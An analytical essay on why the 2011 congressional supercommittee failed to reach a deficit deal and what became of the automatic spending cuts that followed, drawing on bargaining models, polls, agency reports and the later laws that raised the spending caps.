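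Even the effect of the tax pledge depended on what would happen without a deal. An article that Senator Patty Murray's office posted in 2012 explained that once all the Bush tax cuts had expired, restoring them for most families would count as a vote to cut taxes, which Republicans could support without breaking the pledge. In January 2013, many Republicans voted for a law that left top earners paying more in taxes.

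The argument that the parties were too far apart is strong for a large trade of taxes for Medicare savings, but much weaker for a small package that would have reduced the automatic cuts. To show that the committee missed a deal, somebody would need to produce a plan that seven members had privately agreed to sign, preferably with the whips' counts of support in each chamber. Toomey's story that several Democrats were interested in his plan for about a day would be more credible if one of them confirmed it. Whip counts could also support the view that no penalty would have worked, if they showed every version of a deal losing in one chamber even among members who were sure the cuts would happen.

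## The view that failure suited both parties

Some observers thought both parties had reasons to let the talks fail. Gleckman suspected that perhaps none of the leaders wanted a deal. Three arguments support this view. The first is that both parties hoped to bargain from a stronger position after the 2012 election. Democrats may have turned down the Republicans' last, smaller package because they expected better terms in a year. The second is that the committee had already served its purpose by getting the debt limit raised, and the third is that some people wanted the automatic cuts.

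### The election and the expiring tax cuts

Americans would elect a president and a new Congress on 6 November 2012. The Bush tax cuts would expire eight weeks later, and the automatic cuts would begin on 2 January 2013. Both parties would therefore know who had won before either change took effect.

Thurber cites a CBO estimate that extending the tax cuts would cost $3.7 trillion over ten years, about three times what the committee had to save. Schatz believes the automatic cuts were not severe enough to make either side compromise on the tax cuts.

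Democrats could gain by doing nothing. A week before the deadline, Dionne (2011), in *How to succeed through supercommittee's 'failure'*, calculated that deficits would fall by $7.1 trillion over a decade if Congress let the tax cuts expire and the automatic cuts take effect. The American Prospect's *2008 Redux* argued that Republicans could offer Democrats who cared about the deficit almost nothing better than doing nothing. According to The New Republic's *Still Rooting for Failure?*, Democrats "would be fools to offer huge concessions now."

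But the Democrats could not easily carry out the threat. The Nation's *Supercommittee Was About the Bush Tax Cuts* pointed out that middle-class tax cuts would expire too, which Democrats would not allow in a weak economy. To keep those cuts, they would need a new law, and Republicans would try to force a vote before the election. Haskins added that Democrats had shown little courage in earlier votes on the tax cuts.

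According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Supercommittee Stumbles* (2011), Republicans resisted any agreement that did not extend the current tax rates. On taxes alone, they had good reason to settle before those rates expired. But they also had a reason to wait, because they might win the presidency and the Senate.

Either party could hope to win the 2012 presidential election. According to Third Way's *Inside Politics* (2011), Obama led Rick Perry by 11 points and Newt Gingrich and Michele Bachmann by 14 each, but trailed an unnamed "Republican candidate" by three.

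To add the election to the earlier example, suppose the winner can pass its own plan, which it rates at +4, and the loser ends up with something as bad as the automatic cuts, at −10. With an even chance of winning, waiting is worth (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × −10) = −3. The deal is worth −4, so both parties wait. A party would wait at any chance of winning above about 43 percent.

Neither party has to be overconfident for this to happen, because winning is worth so much. The Washington Post, however, doubted that the election would give either party a clear mandate and thought the winners would still have to compromise, according to an editorial quoted by The Week. If winning is worth only +1, waiting averages −4.5 at even odds, and both parties sign a deal. But if each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, which cannot be true of both, each values waiting at −3.4 and holds out.

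Earlier cuts could have changed the decision. If they had begun in early 2012 and lowered each party's payoff by 2 before the election, the value of waiting in the first case would have fallen from −3 to −5, and both parties would have signed. The parties' hopes for the election therefore mattered partly because Congress had scheduled the cuts to begin after it.

### Why bargainers put off a deal

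Economists had studied this kind of delay long before 2011. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) asked why governments put off closing large deficits that everybody knows they will eventually have to close. They described the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. The side that gives in pays more than half of the new taxes. Until then, both sides suffer from inflation and other damaging ways of covering the deficit. Each side knows how much waiting hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other.

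In the working-paper version, Alesina and Drazen (1989) calculate when a side should give in. It should hold out as long as it expects to gain more than it loses by waiting a little longer. The expected gain is the chance that the opponent will concede in that time, multiplied by the value of the concession.

Suppose the side that concedes loses 8 and the other loses 2, so outlasting the opponent is worth 6. If each side loses 1 by waiting another month, waiting is worthwhile as long as the opponent has more than a one-in-six chance of conceding that month. As time passes without a concession, each side learns that its opponent is tougher than it had hoped, until one gives in. If both knew from the start which side waiting would hurt more, that side would concede immediately. If they were going to share the burden equally, neither would gain by waiting.

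In the supercommittee's case, waiting until the election did the parties very little harm. The cuts had not begun, and the promise of them had reassured investors. Alesina and Drazen found that countries settle later if they can make an unsolved deficit easier to live with, for example through indexation, which raises wages and other payments along with prices. The automatic cuts may have had a similar effect in 2011, although Congress had intended them to make delay more painful.

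The model does not include elections, but Alesina and Drazen expected settlements to follow elections with a clear winner. Using data from many countries, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi later found in *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006) that governments were more likely to bring down deficits and inflation during a crisis, early in a new government's term, and when one party had a large majority. In November 2011 the threat of default had passed, Obama was nearing the end of his third year, and each party controlled one chamber of Congress. The United States did have one favorable condition, since the study also found such action more likely in presidential systems.

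Simsek and Yildiz (2016) add the election to the model in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*. Ann and Bob have to divide a dollar, and their bargaining power changes only after important events such as elections. Suppose each expects to be strong enough after the election to get 75 cents. If a dollar received then is worth more than about 67 cents now, each thinks waiting is worth more than 50 cents. No division today can give both that much, so they wait. After the election they know who is stronger, and they settle on terms that favor the winner.

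Simsek and Yildiz expect longer delays before close elections and before those that could change more, so a presidential election should cause longer delays than a midterm. They cite Binder's example from late 1999, when House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate with President Clinton over tax cuts because they hoped to regain the presidency. Their party won, and in 2001 Congress passed the first of the tax cuts that later divided the supercommittee.

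Some broader evidence supports the effect. Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that between 1947 and 1990, Congress enacted 25 percent fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Optimism is one possible explanation. Another comes from the model in Ortner's *A theory of political gridlock* (2017), in which the parties' actions affect their popularity, and gridlock can arise when an election is near and the parties are about equally popular. Simsek and Yildiz also predicted longer delays when a president cannot run again. The data leaned that way, but the result was not statistically significant. Obama could run again, so their model would predict a shorter delay in his case.

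Their model also explains why negotiators often agree at the last minute. If the parties will get nothing after a deadline, they hold out until it is close and then settle, much as they did over the debt limit on 31 July 2011. When the supercommittee missed its deadline, the parties lost the guaranteed vote, but they could still bargain again after the election.

### A committee that bought time

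Thurber argues that the supercommittee succeeded by failing, because Congress seemed to have created it "to buy time" and avoid painful decisions. He treats the long delay before the cuts as evidence of this motive. He compares the committee to more than a dozen earlier panels on fiscal problems, starting with the Hoover Commission of 1947–49. Those panels often gave politicians cover for unpopular changes, but Congress usually ignored their proposals or delayed acting on them.

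The committee had helped the parties get past the August crisis. Stoll (2011) argued in *Good Riddance to the Super Secret Supercommittee* that enough people believed in it for Congress to rush through a $2.1 trillion increase in the debt limit. Before the committee first met, Obama had his borrowing authority and Republicans had a legal promise of savings. When it failed, Obama lost only the possible extra $300 billion in borrowing, and Schatz reported that Democrats hoped the smaller increase would last through the election.

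The committee may have bought time without that being its purpose. The weak economy gave Congress another reason to delay the cuts. Writing detailed rules to protect the committee's bill from a filibuster would also have been a lot of work for a committee that nobody wanted to succeed, though a sham would have needed to look convincing. Boehner publicly urged a deal and, according to Schatz, warned members that the cuts were real and hard to change. Thurber himself writes that nobody knows whether the leaders wanted to put off the decisions until after the election.

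### People who wanted the savings

A person who rates the automatic cuts at −3 instead of −10 will refuse a deal they rate at −4, even if they are certain the cuts will happen.

Several conservatives took roughly this position before the talks ended. In *A Supercommittee Tax Hike Surrender Means Republicans Would Snatch Defeat*, published on 7 November, Mitchell (2011) told Republicans that they could win simply by refusing to raise taxes, because a stalemate would bring automatic savings. Ron Paul and Newt Gingrich, then rivals for the Republican presidential nomination, also wanted to let the cuts happen, according to The New York Sun's *GOP in Danger of Losing Narrative on Taxes as Deadline Looms*. But Kilgore (2011) wrote that conservative activists had no clear common position, although some considered the cuts harmless.

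More people welcomed parts of the outcome after the committee failed. McConnell said the "good news" was that $1.2 trillion would still come off the deficit, though he wanted Obama to make sure the defense cuts did not harm national security. Haskins would have preferred a bigger deal but hoped Congress would leave the cuts alone. He said that they and the August savings would together reduce deficits by about $2 trillion, which was "not gridlock." Nancy Altman, who helped lead a campaign to strengthen Social Security, called the failure a victory for democracy, but she was celebrating because no deal had touched benefits.

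As Congress considered a postponement after the 2012 election, some conservatives were organizing to protect the cuts. In R Street's *Norquist, conservatives would block sequester punt*, Andrew Moylan, the group's outreach director, said "on the whole, sequestration is fine" because it forced people to deal with defense spending. He said a coalition against postponement was forming.

Most of the people who welcomed the cuts before the deadline had no vote on the committee. Committee members Kyl, Toomey and Hensarling wanted to keep the total amount of the cuts but spare the Pentagon. Wanting the cuts to last also conflicts with hoping to rewrite them after an election. The New York Sun's columnist combined the two aims, advising Republicans to take the cuts now and "fight the real battle in November 2012." He expected the defense cuts to last only through 2013, after which a new president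 and Congress could do as they liked.

### Whom voters would blame

Neither party could be sure of escaping blame, but the polls gave them little reason to panic. The table combines figures from *Budget, Taxes, Economic Policy*, a collection of poll results, with a poll by The Hill that The Washington Times reported:

| Poll, November 2011 | Blamed Republicans | Blamed Democrats | Blamed both |
|---|---|---|---|
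| The Hill, 10 November | 45% | 46% (with Obama) | Not reported |
| CNN/ORC, 11–13 November | 42% | 32% | 19% |
| Quinnipiac, 14–20 November | 44% | 38% (with Obama) | Not reported |
| National Journal, 17–20 November | 19% | 18% (with Obama) | 54% |
| Gallup, 21 November | 24% | 15% | 55% |

Much of the variation comes from which answers the polls offered. Gallup and National Journal offered "both" or "all parties equally" as an answer, and most people chose it. In the CNN poll, people had to volunteer that answer, and Republicans did worse than Democrats by 10 points. Quinnipiac found a gap of 6 points, down from 10 three weeks earlier, according to Talking Points Memo's *Quinnipiac*.

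Republicans risked more blame than Democrats if the committee failed, but less than they had risked that summer. In a July CNN poll, 51 percent said they would blame Republicans more than Obama if Congress did not raise the debt limit, according to CNNMoney's *Americans doubt super committee will succeed* (2011). By November, 78 percent thought the committee was unlikely to reach a deal, so failure would surprise few voters. The risk to Republicans grew again when the tax cuts were about to expire. In December 2012, people blamed Republicans rather than Obama by nearly two to one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Public faulting GOP* (2012).

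Gallup's *Americans Blame Both Sides of "Supercommittee" for Failure* (2011) predicted that neither party would suffer much more than the other. Nearly half the public was not following the story closely, and Congress was already so unpopular that another failure could hardly hurt it. This weakened the case for one of the two deals that Smyth and Bianco had thought plausible, in which House Republican leaders would compromise because they feared voters would blame them.

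Gallup found that most people, 54 percent, thought the members should have compromised more, while 29 percent thought they had been right to refuse. But Republicans were divided, and Republican members had to win primaries. Ron Elving argued in *Supercommittee Does Its Real Job For Its Real Bosses* (Northern Public Radio, 2011) that all twelve members knew a deal that angered their constituents, donors and allied interest groups would be worse for them than failure.

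The automatic cuts were unpopular too. In the National Journal poll, 61 percent wanted Congress to stop them and 26 percent wanted them to take effect. A party that promised to cancel or replace them could therefore expect public support, which gave it another reason to put off the decision until the campaign.

### Costly offers and hindsight

Members of both parties made offers that angered their own supporters, which is hard to explain if both parties wanted to fail. Kilgore noted that conservatives had already accused the committee's Republicans of selling out by offering $300 billion in revenue. Thurber writes that the Democrats' proposed health cuts angered their base. By 16 November, House Republican leaders were preparing their members for a deal with new revenue, according to a report by The Hill quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans Prepare to Accept New Tax Revenues* (2011).

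Some of these offers may have been for show. Democrats called Toomey's plan a smoke screen meant to help Republicans escape blame, Schatz reported. Private talks are harder to explain this way, because people who only wanted to look reasonable would have had little reason to work on a deal out of public view. On 13 November, Democrats left dinners and a televised football game to meet in Murray's office and discuss an outline that at least one Republican seemed to support. *The Deficit Deal That Wasn't* (2011) reports that they tentatively agreed on tax rates, revenue, spending cuts and changes to Social Security.

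Serious offers are easier to explain if both parties expected to do better later. A party that expects to lose 3 by waiting will still sign a deal in which it loses 2, so it has a reason to look for one. But two such parties can agree only on a plan whose losses total less than 6, compared with a limit of 20 when both were sure of the automatic cuts. The election could therefore have prevented a deal even among members who were negotiating in good faith.

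The negotiators' plans for taxes also fit this explanation. In mid-November they hoped to give the tax-writing committees broad instructions and leave them to find the revenue later. Burlij (2011), in *Time Running Out for Supercommittee*, noted that this could delay the choices about tax rates until after the 2012 election. But the members had nearly run out of time to write a tax law themselves, so the plan does not prove that they wanted to wait.

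Partisans on both sides quickly saw the failure as deliberate. Before the talks ended, McConnell had accused the White House of hoping they would fail. Two days after they ended, The Patriot Post's *Failure or Success?* (2011) called the committee "a complete success" if its goal had been to re-elect Obama. If the committee had reached a deal, the same people might have called the late start of the cuts and the choice of loyal members clever planning.

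People writing before 21 November did not yet know the result, so their work is better evidence. Dionne, Mitchell and The New Republic had all argued by then for letting the talks fail, so the case for waiting was not invented afterwards. But they were commentators, and their columns cannot show what the twelve members wanted. Obama's victory in 2012 does not show it either, because although Republicans ended up with higher taxes on top earners, a year earlier they had a reasonable hope of winning the election.

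## Was the threat carried out, and whom did it hurt?

Waiting for the 2012 election made sense only if the parties could accept whatever happened to the cuts. Members had little to fear from failing to reach a deal if Congress was likely to cancel the cuts, and they could tolerate cuts that mostly hurt people who had no say in the talks.

### From the veto threat to the order of 1 March 2013

As soon as the committee gave up, some Republicans vowed to stop the Pentagon cuts, Espo reported. The same day, Obama promised to veto "any effort to get rid of" the cuts to either defense or domestic programs (White House, 2011). He said he would accept only a broader plan to reduce deficits.

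Obama's veto threat made it almost impossible for one party to repeal the cuts while he was president. Even a Republican victory in 2012 would not have stopped the cuts from starting, because they were due on 2 January 2013 and a new president would not take office until 20 January. But Obama made the threat publicly on the day the talks ended, so only his private warning to the co-chairs ten days earlier could have influenced the committee.

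The House passed two bills, in May and December 2012, that would have replaced the first year's cuts, mainly those to defense, with savings from domestic programs such as food stamps. This was close to what Kyl, Toomey and Hensarling had wanted. The Senate passed neither bill, and both expired when that Congress ended.

In early January 2013, Congress passed a law that settled the dispute over the expiring tax cuts and delayed the automatic cuts by two months. The law also reduced the first year's automatic cuts from $109 billion to $85 billion and lowered the 2014 spending caps by about $7 billion.

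Congress did not agree on a replacement in the two months. Boehner told the Senate to act first, because the House had already passed two bills. According to the Wilson Center, House Republicans had not revived those bills because they feared that the new House would reject them. On 28 February the Senate considered a Democratic and a Republican alternative, and neither got the 60 votes it needed. In 2011 the guaranteed vote would have let a committee bill pass without 60 votes, but that guarantee had expired fourteen months earlier.

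Obama met congressional leaders on 1 March and ordered the cuts the same day. The *Sequestration Order for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013), published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to reduce every non-exempt account by the amount OMB had calculated. In a report that day, OMB called the cuts "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that nobody had intended to use.

Lawmakers who had doubted in 2011 that the cuts would happen were wrong, though they were partly right about the size. The cuts began two months late, at 78 percent of the planned amount for the first year.

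### The first year's cuts

The smaller total did not help every program equally. The table compares OMB's calculation of September 2012 with the amounts in the March order, which GAO checked:

| Type of spending | Planned cut (billions) | Cut ordered (billions) | Percentage ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, discretionary | $54.6 | $42.6 | 7.8 |
| Defense, mandatory | $0.07 | $0.05 | 7.9 |
| Medicare payments | $11.1 | $11.3 | 2.0 |
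| Other programs, discretionary | $38.0 | $25.8 | 5.0 |
| Other programs, mandatory | $5.6 | $5.5 | 5.1 |

Medicare got no relief because its cut was still at the 2 percent limit, so other domestic programs got the benefit instead. The cut to their discretionary funding shrank by almost a third, while the defense cut shrank by 22 percent.

Agencies had to make a full year's cuts in the seven months left in the fiscal year, so the cuts were more severe than the annual percentages suggest. CRFB's *The Latest Official Sequester Numbers* puts the effective reduction at about 13 percent for defense and 12 percent for other programs. The defense figure is consistent with a seven-month calculation, but for other programs, a 5 percent annual cut made in seven months comes to about 9 percent, not 12.

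### Output and jobs

In February 2013, CBO (2013) estimated that the economy would grow 1.4 percent that year with the cuts and 0.6 percentage points faster without them. It also estimated that canceling the cuts would create or save the equivalent of 750,000 full-time jobs by the end of the year.

To reach these figures, CBO first estimated that the order would reduce government payments by $42 billion before the fiscal year ended in September. The order canceled $85 billion in funding, but agencies often pay their bills over several years. CBO then estimated how much a dollar of government spending raises demand, and used the midpoint of its range.

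CBO's *How Eliminating the Automatic Spending Reductions Specified by the Budget Control Act* (July 2013) estimated that canceling the cuts from August would raise federal spending by $14 billion in fiscal year 2013 and $90 billion in 2014. By the third quarter of 2014, output would be 0.7 percent higher and 900,000 more people would have jobs, though the gains could range from 0.2 to 1.2 percent for output and from 300,000 to 1.6 million for jobs. CBO's *Economic Effects in 2014 of Eliminating the Automatic Spending Reductions* estimated that canceling the fiscal year 2014 cuts would raise output by 0.5 percent and add 600,000 jobs, averaged over the whole of 2014.

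These estimates come from models, because nobody could observe the economy without the cuts. CBO also warned that canceling the cuts would add to the debt and eventually reduce output. Still, the central estimates indicate serious harm from a penalty equal to about half a percent of the economy.

Voters could not easily trace much of this harm to the cuts. Payroll taxes and taxes on high incomes rose the same winter, and CBO expected them to slow growth about as much as the cuts. A company that hired fewer people in 2013 could not easily tell which policy was responsible, and its workers were even less likely to know.

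### What agencies cut

GAO collected information from senior finance officials at 23 agencies for *2013 Sequestration* (2014). Agencies reported that they reduced help with education, housing and nutrition, awarded fewer research grants, and put off building and computer projects. Seven agencies furloughed more than 770,000 employees, putting them on unpaid leave for one to seven days. Less visible measures were more common. Twenty agencies cut travel, 19 limited hiring, and 16 delayed or scaled back contracts or grants for their main work.

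Most of the furloughed employees were civilians at the Defense Department. By September 2013, the department estimated that it had furloughed 640,592 of its 767,062 civilian employees for six days, according to GAO figures reported by ClearanceJobs (2014). The furloughs saved about $1.2 billion, roughly 3 percent of the $37.2 billion the department lost in discretionary funding. The military also canceled or reduced training for some units that were not about to deploy.

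GAO's second *2013 Sequestration* report, published in May 2014, found that public housing authorities had helped about 41,000 fewer very poor households pay their rent than in 2012, a drop of 2.2 percent.

Agencies reduced the immediate damage by moving money to their most urgent work and using funds left over from earlier years. GAO warned that they might be less able to do this again. It also found many effects impossible to measure because some agencies had no performance data, some grants went out late in the year, and other causes were hard to rule out. The list of known harms is therefore incomplete, though agencies had a reason to stress the damage from cuts to their own budgets.

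The slow start was awkward for the White House, which had predicted dramatic consequences. Wolfensberger wrote in his Wilson Center column on the sixth day of the cuts that "the only thing that has fallen is the administration's credibility." He expected the real damage to come over a longer period. He may have been right, but damage that builds up over years puts little pressure on legislators to settle quickly.

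### Relief for air travelers

Within weeks, on 26 March, Congress passed a law to fund the government through September. The law kept the cuts but gave extra money to short-term defense needs, food inspectors and Head Start, a preschool program for poor children. According to Reynolds and Wallach, Congress paid for this by cutting spending elsewhere, including at the Department of Energy and the agency that screens airline passengers.

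Congress helped air traffic control faster. On 21 April the Federal Aviation Administration began furloughing controllers, and flights were soon delayed. The Senate passed a bill to fix the problem on 25 April without a recorded vote. The House passed it the next day by 361 to 41, just before members left for a week's recess, and Obama signed it on 1 May. The law let the Transportation Department move up to $253 million (about 0.3 percent of the year's cuts), much of it from airport construction grants, to keep controllers at work.

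Delayed flights were obvious immediately and angered airlines, business travelers and members of Congress, who fly home most weekends. The families who did not get help with their rent had been on waiting lists, and many would never have known that the cuts were the reason. Congress passed an emergency law to address the flight delays but no comparable law for these families.

Congress had also helped Head Start, so wealth alone did not determine who got relief. The controllers' problem was unusually easy to solve because the money was already available elsewhere in the same department. But each exception reduced the pressure to replace the cuts as a whole. Congress had satisfied one of the loudest groups for about $250 million, and a penalty meant to force a deal depends on complaints from people with influence.

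### Four laws that raised the caps

From 2014 the automatic cuts to discretionary spending took the form of lower caps. Congress raised those caps for every remaining year, in four laws that each covered two years. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019):

| Law | Increase for defense (billions) | Increase for other programs (billions) | New end date for mandatory cuts |
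|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014: $22; 2015: $9 | 2014: $22; 2015: $9 | 2023 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016: $25; 2017: $15 | 2016: $25; 2017: $15 | 2025 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018: $80; 2019: $85 | 2018: $63; 2019: $68 | 2027 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020: $90; 2021: $81 | 2020: $78; 2021: $72 | 2029 |

Patty Murray, the supercommittee's former Democratic co-chair, negotiated the first of these laws with Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee. They paid for the higher caps partly with higher fees on airline tickets and larger pension contributions from federal workers. Boehner negotiated the second law shortly before he resigned as Speaker.

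Congress needed votes from both parties each time because a minority of senators could filibuster. In February 2018, Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers but needed Democratic votes in the Senate to raise the defense cap, so Democrats could demand more money for domestic programs in return. In 2013 and 2015, defense and nondefense spending received equal increases, which became known as the parity principle. In 2018, defense received a larger increase, but both categories ended up above their original caps by the same amount. The 2019 law did not follow any version of the principle.

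The cuts therefore led to bipartisan agreements, but these raised spending instead of reducing the long-term deficit. Each party wanted to protect a different half of the budget, and both could do so by agreeing to ease the cuts.

### How much of the discretionary cut survived

The next table combines defense and other programs, in billions of dollars. The "planned cut" is the original cap minus the cap after the automatic cut. The "surviving cut" is the original cap minus the final cap. The 2013 cuts canceled money that Congress had already provided, so for that year the table calculates the cap after the automatic cut by subtracting the cuts OMB had planned from the original cap, and the final cap by subtracting the cuts Obama ordered.

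| Fiscal year | Original cap | After automatic cut | Final cap | Planned cut | Surviving cut | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,047 | 954 | 979 | 93 | 68 | 74% |
| 2014 | 1,066 | 973 | 1,012 | 93 | 54 | 58% |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 994 | 1,013 | 92 | 73 | 79% |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,015 | 1,066 | 92 | 41 | 45% |
| 2017 | 1,131 | 1,040 | 1,070 | 91 | 61 | 67% |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 | 91 | None (52 above original) | 0% |
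| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,092 | 1,244 | 90 | None (62 above original) | 0% |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,120 | 1,289 | 88 | None (81 above original) | 0% |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,146 | 1,299 | 88 | None (65 above original) | 0% |

(The Congressional Research Service's own estimates for 2013 imply a surviving cut of only $45 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the $68 billion in discretionary cuts that Obama ordered.)

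About 65 percent of the discretionary cuts planned for 2013 to 2017 took effect, and none of those planned for later years did. Over all nine years, roughly $297 billion of the planned $818 billion in cuts took effect, or 36 percent. From 2018, Congress also raised the caps above their original levels, by $260 billion in total. Subtracting that leaves a net reduction of $37 billion, less than 5 percent of the plan.

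The second calculation is harsher and perhaps unfair, because a Congress that had never faced automatic cuts might also have raised the original caps by 2018. But the increases grew abruptly that year, from an average of $38 billion a year under the earlier laws to $148 billion a year under the 2018 law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Equal dollar increases in the defense and nondefense caps reversed a larger share of the nondefense cut. The planned cut was about $55 billion a year for defense and about $37 billion for other discretionary programs, because Medicare and other mandatory programs absorbed part of the nondefense half. From 2014 to 2017, 68 percent of the planned cut to the defense cap remained in effect, compared with 54 percent for other discretionary programs.

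### War funding outside the caps

The Pentagon had another source of money. The Budget Control Act raised the caps automatically to cover any spending that Congress and the president labeled as emergency funding or as "overseas contingency operations", the budget term for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Act did not define war funding or limit its amount, so the Pentagon could receive money for ordinary needs under this label without breaking its cap, if Congress and the president agreed. In 2015 Congress set targets for war funding in the next two years, but the targets were not binding.

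The Senate Budget Committee later counted nearly $1 trillion in spending outside the caps, in addition to the increases in the first three budget laws. That is more than the entire planned discretionary cut. Not all of it was evasion, because the total includes disaster relief and other permitted exceptions, and much of it paid for wars that the caps had never covered. But defense received more of this money than other programs in every year from 2012 to 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the defense cap overstates how tightly the cuts constrained the Pentagon.

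### The mandatory cuts in 2026

Congress raised the discretionary caps until nothing remained of the automatic reduction, but it has extended the mandatory cuts ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026). The mandatory cuts, originally scheduled to end in 2021, now run through fiscal year 2032, and Medicare's continue for five months of the 2033 round.

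The extensions are useful to Congress because official estimates count them as savings. Legislators can spend more now and pay for it, on paper, with another year of cuts nearly a decade away. For example, the December 2013 deal reduced the yearly increases in some military pensions, and when Congress restored most of that money soon afterward, it extended the mandatory cuts by a year. It added another year in the 2020 pandemic relief law and another in the 2021 infrastructure law.

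The Concord Coalition's *Budget Process Changes or Trigger Mechanisms Can Not Substitute for Political Will* criticizes Congress for paying for higher caps mainly with accounting gimmicks and these extensions. But the later cuts have so far mostly taken effect, so the extensions are not entirely a gimmick. Medicare was the main exception. Congress suspended its cut from May 2020 to March 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, then set it at 1 percent for three months before restoring the full 2 percent.

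For 2027 the rates are 2 percent for Medicare and some other health programs, 5.7 percent for other nondefense programs and 8.3 percent for defense, as OMB's *FY 2027 BBEDCA Sequestration* (2026) sets out. Congress has frozen these rates at their 2021 levels. The programs keep growing, so the amounts grow too:

| Fiscal year | Medicare and some other health programs (billions) | Other nondefense programs (billions) | Defense (billions) | Total (billions) |
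|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $11.4 | $5.4 | $0.05 | $16.8 |
| 2017 | $12.7 | $5.3 | $0.7 | $18.7 |
| 2021 | $16.2 | $4.6 | $0.9 | $21.7 |
| 2024 | $19.0 | $6.5 | $2.0 | $27.5 |
| 2027 | $27.4 | $7.9 | $2.9 | $38.2 |

These are OMB's estimates at the time of each order. They do not reflect the suspension of Medicare's cut, and some of the money that agencies lose from special funds becomes available again the next year. By these estimates, the orders for the six years since 2021 total about $182 billion, more than the $171 billion for the original nine years.

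Most of the 2027 cuts were due to begin on 1 October 2026, and Medicare's new round is due on 1 April 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026). The 2027 cuts apply to 260 accounts. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that funding from the 2025 tax and spending law would be "largely unaffected". In 2032 the rate of cuts will fall to 4 percent for defense and 2.8 percent for other nondefense programs, but remain at 2 percent for Medicare.

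The discretionary caps, by contrast, are gone. The Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* notes that Congress set new ones for 2024 and 2025 in another debt-limit deal, and that those have also lapsed. So the part of the penalty meant to alarm the Pentagon's supporters ended years ago, but hospitals and doctors still face the 2 percent cut, which some of them had preferred to a deal in 2011.

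### What happened to the cuts and the three explanations

What happened to the cuts partly supports the critics of the penalty's design. In the original nine years, about $297 billion of the discretionary cuts and roughly $140 billion of the mandatory ones survived, after allowing for Medicare's suspension. That is about 45 percent of the $984 billion in the formula. In the running example, a party that rates the full penalty at −10 would lose 4.5 at 45 percent strength, barely more than the 4 it would lose by signing a deal. The example's numbers are invented, so the closeness of 4.5 to 4 means nothing, but the calculation shows that lawmakers could discount the penalty heavily without expecting Congress to repeal it.

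The cuts were fairly easy for the two parties to loosen together but hard for either to remove alone. In Brookings' *The Perils of Automatic Budgeting*, Wallach argues that automatic budget devices keep disappointing because later voters and their representatives need not respect earlier decisions. Yet McCain and his allies could not cancel the defense cuts on their own, and neither party could pass its own replacement. A member who refused a deal in 2011 could reasonably expect relief later, as long as the other party got some too.

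Events after March 2013 also support the view that the parties were too far apart. By then the cuts were clearly real, but the parties still did not trade large tax increases for large savings in Medicare and Social Security. This is not a clean test of what the committee would have done had it been certain of the cuts, because the guaranteed vote had expired and a large deal seemed less urgent as the deficit fell from 7.0 percent of the economy in 2012 to an expected 5.3 percent in 2013. The four budget laws also show that the parties could agree on smaller bargains when both wanted to escape the same penalty.

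The record offers less support for the view that failure suited both parties. In 2013, after the election, neither party managed to rewrite the cuts on its own terms, though either may have hoped to in 2011. Conservatives who wanted the savings got about two-thirds of the discretionary ones for five years. In February 2018 a Republican president and Congress gave up the savings for 2018 and 2019, which suggests that the party as a whole cared more about military spending than about keeping the cuts. Congress gave up the savings for 2020 and 2021 in August 2019, when Democrats controlled the House. Both parties eventually found the mandatory cuts useful as a way to pay for other laws, but not until December 2013, two years after the committee failed, so this is poor evidence of what its members wanted.

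## Have other penalties written into law forced agreement?

The supercommittee's failure alone doesn't show whether a better penalty would have worked. If bad design was the problem, Congress should sometimes have reached agreement under other penalties that came sooner, hurt both parties or were harder to cancel. Congress has written many penalties into law since 1985. Three months before it created the supercommittee, a Senate committee asked three experts what the early penalties had achieved.

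### The hearing of May 2011

Susan Irving of the Government Accountability Office and Paul Van de Water of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 4 May 2011. Both thought that penalties were better at enforcing agreements than at forcing them, according to the hearing transcript, *Budget Enforcement Mechanisms* (2011). In her written testimony, *Budget Process* (2011), Irving concluded that "no process change can force agreement where one does not exist," though she told the senators that a process change could still encourage one. Max Baucus chaired the hearing and Jon Kyl attended, so two future members of the supercommittee had a chance to hear the case against using penalties to force a deal.

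Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator and co-author of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, was more hopeful. In *Gramm-Rudman as a Deficit Control Device* (2011), he argued that the threat of across-the-board cuts gave legislators both a motive and an excuse, because they could tell angry voters that the alternative was worse. In the running example, each party loses 4 by signing a deal and 10 if the penalty takes effect. If half the loss from signing is blame from a party's own voters, and the excuse removes that blame, the loss falls to 2. The penalty then needs to be only 20 percent likely, rather than 40 percent, to make signing worthwhile.

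The witnesses also disagreed about taxes. Van de Water wanted any penalty to include automatic tax increases, because opponents of new revenue could otherwise get what they wanted "simply by sitting on their hands." Automatic defense cuts had put pressure on Ronald Reagan, who was seeking a larger military budget, but Van de Water thought that only taxes could create similar pressure in 2011. Gramm replied that automatic tax increases would tempt some legislators to avoid hard choices by doing nothing and letting the formula take effect.

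Each man feared that the other party would not mind the penalty. Both fears were reasonable, and they are a reason for the penalty to cover both taxes and spending, as Irving favored. Congress chose spending cuts alone, and by November some Republicans on the supercommittee were describing the savings as good news, much as Van de Water had warned.

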